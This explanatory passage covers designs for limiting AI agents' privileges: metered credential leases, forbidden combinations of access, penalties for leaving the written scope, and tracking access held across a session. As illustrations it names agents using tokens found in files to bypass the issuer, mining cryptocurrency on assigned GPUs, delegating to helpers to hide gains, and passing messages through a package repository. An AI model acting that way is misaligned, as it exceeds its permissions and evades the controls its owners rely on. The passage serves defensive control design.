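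They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The cost per minute is the sum of these weights, multiplied by a factor that grows as the session approaches a forbidden combination. One forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things outside. The factor is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The issuer always refuses the third. Repeated requests also raise the cost.

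In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It reads the code for six minutes, then adds write permission for another six, and gives up both permissions when it finishes. This uses 93 units of its budget. Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would use 240. These figures come from a simulation with illustrative settings, so they don't show that a real agent would choose the option that uses less. An agent has no natural reason to save its budget. Parkinson and colleagues propose using ToolPrivBench to test whether showing agents how many units their options use changes their choices, and whether it does so without an enforced limit.

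Deducting from the agent's budget for every minute of access would keep penalizing it for stolen access, which the stepwise baseline does not do. Helpers would share the budget of the agent that started them, so the agent could not hide a gain by delegating. Both advantages depend on the issuer having a record of the access. An agent could use a token it found in a file without reducing its budget, because the token never went through the issuer. Preventing this would require the servers to refuse every credential that the issuer hasn't leased.

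### Using both additions

A designer could combine the two additions by subtracting two penalties from the task reward, one for endangering the owner's aims and one for leaving the written scope. The table takes the first penalty from the worst-use calculation and sets the second at 1 for any action outside the scope. In the last column, each action is the only way to earn a task reward of 1, and the weights are 0.5 for endangering the owner's aims and 1.5 for leaving the scope.

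| Action | Endangered aims | Outside the scope | Reward after both charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the library | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Collect the administrator's token supplied for the job | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Copy an identical token found in a file | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mine cryptocurrency on the assigned GPUs | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The separate permission penalty distinguishes the two identical tokens and penalizes the mining. The penalty for endangered aims is still useful because it gives the agent a higher reward for using a narrower credential if one could also do the certificate job. It also discourages dangerous access that the people who wrote the scope forgot to mention.

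The second column is only as good as the written scope, and one scope rarely suits every task. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs only two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, across every repository its user can reach. A narrower token would suit this task but not the next, which might be to fix a build. Asking the user to approve each extension is not a reliable fix, because users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of such requests.

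Labels can also be wrong. If someone wrongly marks a tool as unable to send data out, an agent can assemble a forbidden combination without triggering a refusal. Iyer and Babu had two people label each tool and took the higher rating when the labelers disagreed, because a needless check does less harm than an unguarded tool. But a tool's label doesn't cover the purpose of each use, so labeling wouldn't have flagged the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged through the package repository.

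A series of permitted steps can exceed the scope even if every label is right, and Iyer and Babu say their ratings of single tools miss this. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the issuer record what kinds of access a session has held, including access the agent has since given up. An agent that had read untrusted text and a customer database could then not post to a public website later in the session, even after losing access to the database. The rule would also block an agent from legitimately moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception. It covers only combinations that somebody has already forbidden, and the issuer can't track data that the agent passes to an unrelated account.
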